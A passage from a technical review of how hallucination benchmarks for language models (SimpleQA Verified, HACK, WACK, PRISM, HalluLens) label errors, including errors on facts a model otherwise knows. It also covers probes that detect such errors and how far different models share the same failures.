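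In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed questions with conflicting sources and thinned out groups of similar ones, such as 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Within each group, they preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered wrongly. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all three models answered correctly.

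Both versions grade an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade separates "I don't know" from a false answer, which exact match in *HACK* does not do. But a model can also decline a question it could have answered. On short questions in *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct declined 52% and answered 30% correctly, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is the same size, declined 20% and answered 40% correctly. If the two models know roughly the same facts, the older model knew the answer to about three in ten of the additional questions it declined (10 of 32 percentage points).

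The usual test also gives each model only one prompt per question. In *Thinking to Recall*, meaningless filler alone raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, so the model must have been able to answer some of the questions it got wrong in the ordinary test.

Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times at a temperature of 1. They used the results to measure calibration, meaning how closely the frequency of a model's most common answer matches its accuracy. They could instead have tested knowledge by counting how many of the 100 answers were correct, and that test would have been much larger than the one in *HACK*.

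Researchers could run the whole *HACK* procedure on SimpleQA Verified, but they would get very few HK+ errors. If a model reliably knew 200 of the 1,000 answers and failed on 5% of them under an eliciting prompt, the dataset would have ten HK+ errors. At the same rate, a model that knew 600 would produce only 30. The difficulty filters help the benchmark distinguish between strong models, but they remove many of the questions that an HK+ dataset needs. TriviaQA, which Wei and colleagues consider too easy for today's models, is a better source.

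### Why a model's own errors are not enough

Researchers can avoid wrong answers written by another model by letting each model answer for itself. Many who train probes to detect errors already do this. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything. They used five instruction-tuned models with at most nine billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. The probe's target was the share of wrong answers,

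ŷ = (1/N) Σ Z_j,

where N is 10, and Z_j is 1 if answer j is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Earlier probes of this kind usually learned from a single greedy answer to each question, which can mislead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and 90 different wrong answers 1% each. Greedy decoding picks the right answer, so the question counts as correct, although 90% of sampled answers would be wrong. Probes trained on the share of sampled answers that were wrong performed at least as well as those trained on greedy labels. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, the largest gain was for Gemma-4-E2B, where the probe's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.78.

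These labels are specific to each model, but they describe its errors under only one prompt. If Llama answered one question with "Arctic fox" and the question about pipers with "12" all ten times under that prompt, both questions would have an error share of 1, even though Llama can correctly answer "polar bear" to the first under a different prompt.

The ten answers could serve as a knowledge test if the researchers treated their prompt as the reference prompt. They would still yield no HK+ errors, because the same answers can't show both that the model knows a fact and that it gets that fact wrong. Simhi and colleagues note in WACK that several earlier model-specific datasets also leave out the cause of the error.

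### How much do models have in common?

If different models knew the same facts and failed on the same ones, labels made for one model would work for the others. Simhi and colleagues tested this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index of two sets is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Even independent sets overlap by chance. If each contains a share p of all the questions, they share p² of the questions and together cover 2p − p², so the expected index is p / (2 − p). This is about 0.03 for sets that each hold 5% of the questions, and about 0.06 for 12%.

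The table compares the measured overlap between pairs of models with the overlap expected by chance, calculated from the published shares of known facts and HK+ errors.

| Sets compared | Measured overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, TriviaQA | about 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Known facts, Natural Questions | about 0.6 | 0.19 |
| HK+ errors in WACK, snowballing and personas | 0.10–0.36 | 0.02–0.13 |
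| HK+ errors in *HACK*, milder prompts | 0.09–0.16 | 0.02–0.07 |

The comparisons of HK+ errors include only questions that both models know. If both models make the same number of HK+ errors, an index of 0.09 to 0.16 means that 17 to 28% of one model's errors are also errors for the other. If the errors were independent, only about 4 to 14% would be. The models mostly fail on different facts, but they share more failures than expected by chance. The lowest scores in WACK may be an exception, because they could be close to chance if they come from snowballing, where errors are common.

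Some of the shared errors may concern facts that are hard for any model trained on similar text to recall. Others may come from faulty gold answers, which someone could find by reading the shared errors.

The choice of model also seems to matter more than the choice among mild prompts. In *HACK*, one model's errors under two prompts overlap far more than two models' errors under the same prompt.

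When *HACK* compares HK+ errors between models, it defines the union as all questions that are not HK- for the two models, which doesn't fit its reported scores. With that denominator, the index could never exceed the share of known questions on which a model fails, which is at most about 6% on TriviaQA. Even two models that failed on exactly the same questions would score at most about 0.06, yet the lowest reported score is 0.09. The scores do fit the ordinary definition, in which the union contains every question that is HK+ for at least one of the models. *HACK* uses that definition when it compares prompts, so the description for models is probably a mistake.

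HK+ errors are so rare that even a small difference in what two models know makes it risky to share labels between them. The more exact figure in *HACK* for TriviaQA is an overlap of 0.82, which means that one model knows about 90% of the facts that another knows. Llama knows the answers to 15,829 TriviaQA questions and Gemma knows the answers to 16,097, so at this overlap they would share about 14,400. That leaves about 1,400 that Llama knows and Gemma does not reliably know.

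Suppose a researcher used Llama's list of known facts to label Gemma's errors under the truthful prompts. Gemma fails on about 4% of the facts it knows, which would give roughly 570 real HK+ errors among the shared questions. If it also got half of the 1,400 questions that only Llama knows wrong, those 700 errors would be falsely labelled HK+ and would make up more than half of the group. The problem would be worse on Natural Questions, where the overlap in knowledge is only 0.64.

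### Probes trained on generic and model-specific data

In WACK, Simhi and colleagues tested whether generic data can at least train a probe to detect HK+ errors. Their generic dataset paired each question with the gold answer and a plausible wrong answer written by Mistral. Their model-specific dataset contained HK+ errors and correct answers that the model under study had produced. For both datasets, they put the snowballing examples at the start of the prompt and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the answer. They then tested every probe on the model's own HK+ errors and correct answers.

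The probes trained on generic data were always less accurate. In a footnote to *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues report the same result from a further comparison.

They also tried to predict HK+ errors before the model answered, using its activations at the last token of the question. Model-specific probes had some success. A generic dataset can't provide training data for this task, because every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The two examples have identical activations before the answer begins, but one is labeled "correct" and the other "hallucination", so no classifier can learn to separate them.

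Simhi and colleagues therefore took the generic probes trained at the end of the answer and applied them at the end of the question. On Mistral, these probes did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. However, they had not been trained at that position. Model-specific probes moved in the same way reached only 60 to 70% in some layers on TriviaQA and did poorly on Natural Questions, so the change of position probably explains part of the failure. The identical activations are a stronger argument against generic data than this experiment.

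The comparison after the answer may also favour the model-specific probes, because the test set was of the same kind as their training data and probes generally do best on data like those they learned from. The generic wrong answers also came from Mistral, even for the probes on Llama and Gemma. A probe might therefore have learned to recognise text that the model would be unlikely to write, which does not help it detect errors the model does write. Even Mistral's own probe learned from wrong answers that Mistral wrote on request.

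The experiment therefore shows that a model's own HK+ errors make better training data than invented errors, but not why. Two more training sets would help:

- HK+ errors from a different model would show whether the errors have to be the model's own.
- The model's own errors without a knowledge test, which would mix HK+ and HK-, would show how much the knowledge labels add.

### PRISM: a cause for every question

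Some benchmark developers claim to separate the causes of errors, but they assign each item to a cause before any model answers. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 24 models on 9,448 items in four categories.

| Category | Items | Examples of items | What an error is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 1,933 | Common misconceptions, people with the same name | The model has stored wrong or outdated information |
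| Knowledge missing | 2,078 | Invented entities, recent news, specialist science | The model lacks the fact |
| Reasoning error | 2,995 | Mathematics, code, summaries | The model has the facts but combines them wrongly |
| Instruction-following error | 2,442 | Length limits, required formats | The model has the knowledge and can reason, but breaks a rule in the prompt |

One kind of knowledge error, factual distortion, is defined much like HK+, as a false answer given "despite possessing relevant knowledge". But 471 of these items come from TruthfulQA, and the researchers did not test whether each model had the relevant knowledge. A language model assigned the category after reading each question with its reference answer. Eighty experts then reviewed the items for clarity, relevance and consistency. Their review can improve the questions, but each question still has the same category for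 all 24 models, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-5.2.

For some items, the assumed cause is reasonable for any model. No model can have learned facts about something the researchers invented. If a mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a missing fact. A program can check whether an answer meets a length limit without any information about what the model has learned. *PRISM* can therefore show, for example, that a model is worse at following instructions than at reasoning.

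The assumption is much weaker for real facts. The recent news dates from March to November 2025, so a model trained later may have read it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for some of the models they tested, because not all developers disclose when their training data ends. The "knowledge missing" category also contains 254 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. A model may well know the answers to some of these, and when it answers wrongly, it may have failed to recall the fact. Wu and colleagues attribute some errors in this category to the model not effectively retrieving knowledge it has, and some of these could be HK+ errors.

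In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its error rate rose from 12% to 30% in the "knowledge missing" category and from 43% to 67% in the "knowledge error" category. The model may have lost facts, become worse at producing them or become less likely to decline to answer, and the fixed categories can't separate these explanations.

### HalluLens: what the training data contained

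*HalluLens* defines a hallucination differently, as an answer that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. For example, a model whose training ended in 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This is now a factual error, but Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data.

They separate two sources of errors that don't depend on a text in the prompt. To measure "modeling errors", they ask about material from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data. To measure the effect of knowledge gaps, they ask about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". A language model writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, which makes it hard for developers to train on the test. The results are still stable, with an average standard deviation of about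 one percentage point over three runs. But as in *PRISM*, they assume the source of each error in advance.

The two tests together show how willing a model is to answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct accepted invented things as real 86% of the time and declined 8% of the short Wikipedia questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted invented things 13% of the time but declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions. A benchmark with only one of these tests would make one model look much better than it is.

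Neither test establishes what a model knows about a real subject, because a model can be trained on a fact without storing it. Even the largest Gemma3 model failed to encode almost a quarter of the WikiProfile facts, which all come from Wikipedia. *HalluLens* would treat a wrong answer about such a fact as a modeling error, while *HACK* would label it HK- if the model never answered correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) relies on a similar assumption, using closed-book questions with answers supported by Wikipedia because models were probably trained on it.

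*HalluLens* sorts errors by what the model is likely to have seen in training, while *HACK* sorts them by what the model can produce, so a wrong answer about a Wikipedia fact can be either HK+ or HK-. The category in *HalluLens* is still reasonable, because failing to absorb a fact from the training data is a failure of the model or its training, and a developer may want to measure it.

### What model-specific labels cost

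Researchers have to rebuild model-specific labels for every model and every new or fine-tuned version. But a question set such as SimpleQA Verified remains usable until models can answer nearly all of its questions or the answers leak into their training data.

The procedure also needs many more answers than SimpleQA Verified, which takes 1,000 per model. The knowledge test in *HACK* takes about 144,000 on TriviaQA (24,001 questions with six answers each), and each eliciting prompt adds almost 16,000 for a model like Llama. With four such prompts, the total is about 207,000 answers per model, or roughly five million for the 24 models that *PRISM* covers. This is practical for small models because each answer has at most five tokens, but a model that writes hundreds of tokens of thinking before each answer would need much more compute. Using SliCK's 170 answers per question on the same TriviaQA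 questions would take about four million answers for a single model.

HK+ rates are also hard to compare between models, because the second stage tests each model on different questions. In an invented example, model A knows 9,000 common facts and fails on 5% of them under an eliciting prompt. Model B knows the same 9,000 facts and 3,000 rarer ones. It fails on 4% of the common facts and 20% of the rarer ones, which gives 960 errors among 12,000 facts, or 8%. Model B has the higher HK+ rate even though it knows more facts and fails less often on the facts both models know.

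Comparing models only on the facts they all know would avoid this, but adding a weak model could remove most of the questions. Researchers can also report every outcome as a share of the original questions, which are the same for all models. The table does this for TriviaQA with the truthful prompts, using figures calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
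|---|---|---|---|
| Known and still correct | 62.4% | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| Known, then wrong (HK+) | 3.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Middle range | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Never correct in the knowledge test (HK-) | 30.6% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Each column now covers the same 24,001 questions, so a model that knows more rare facts gets credit for them in the first row even if it sometimes gets them wrong. The HK+ row still has to be read alongside the others, because a model that knows almost nothing would have hardly any HK+ errors.
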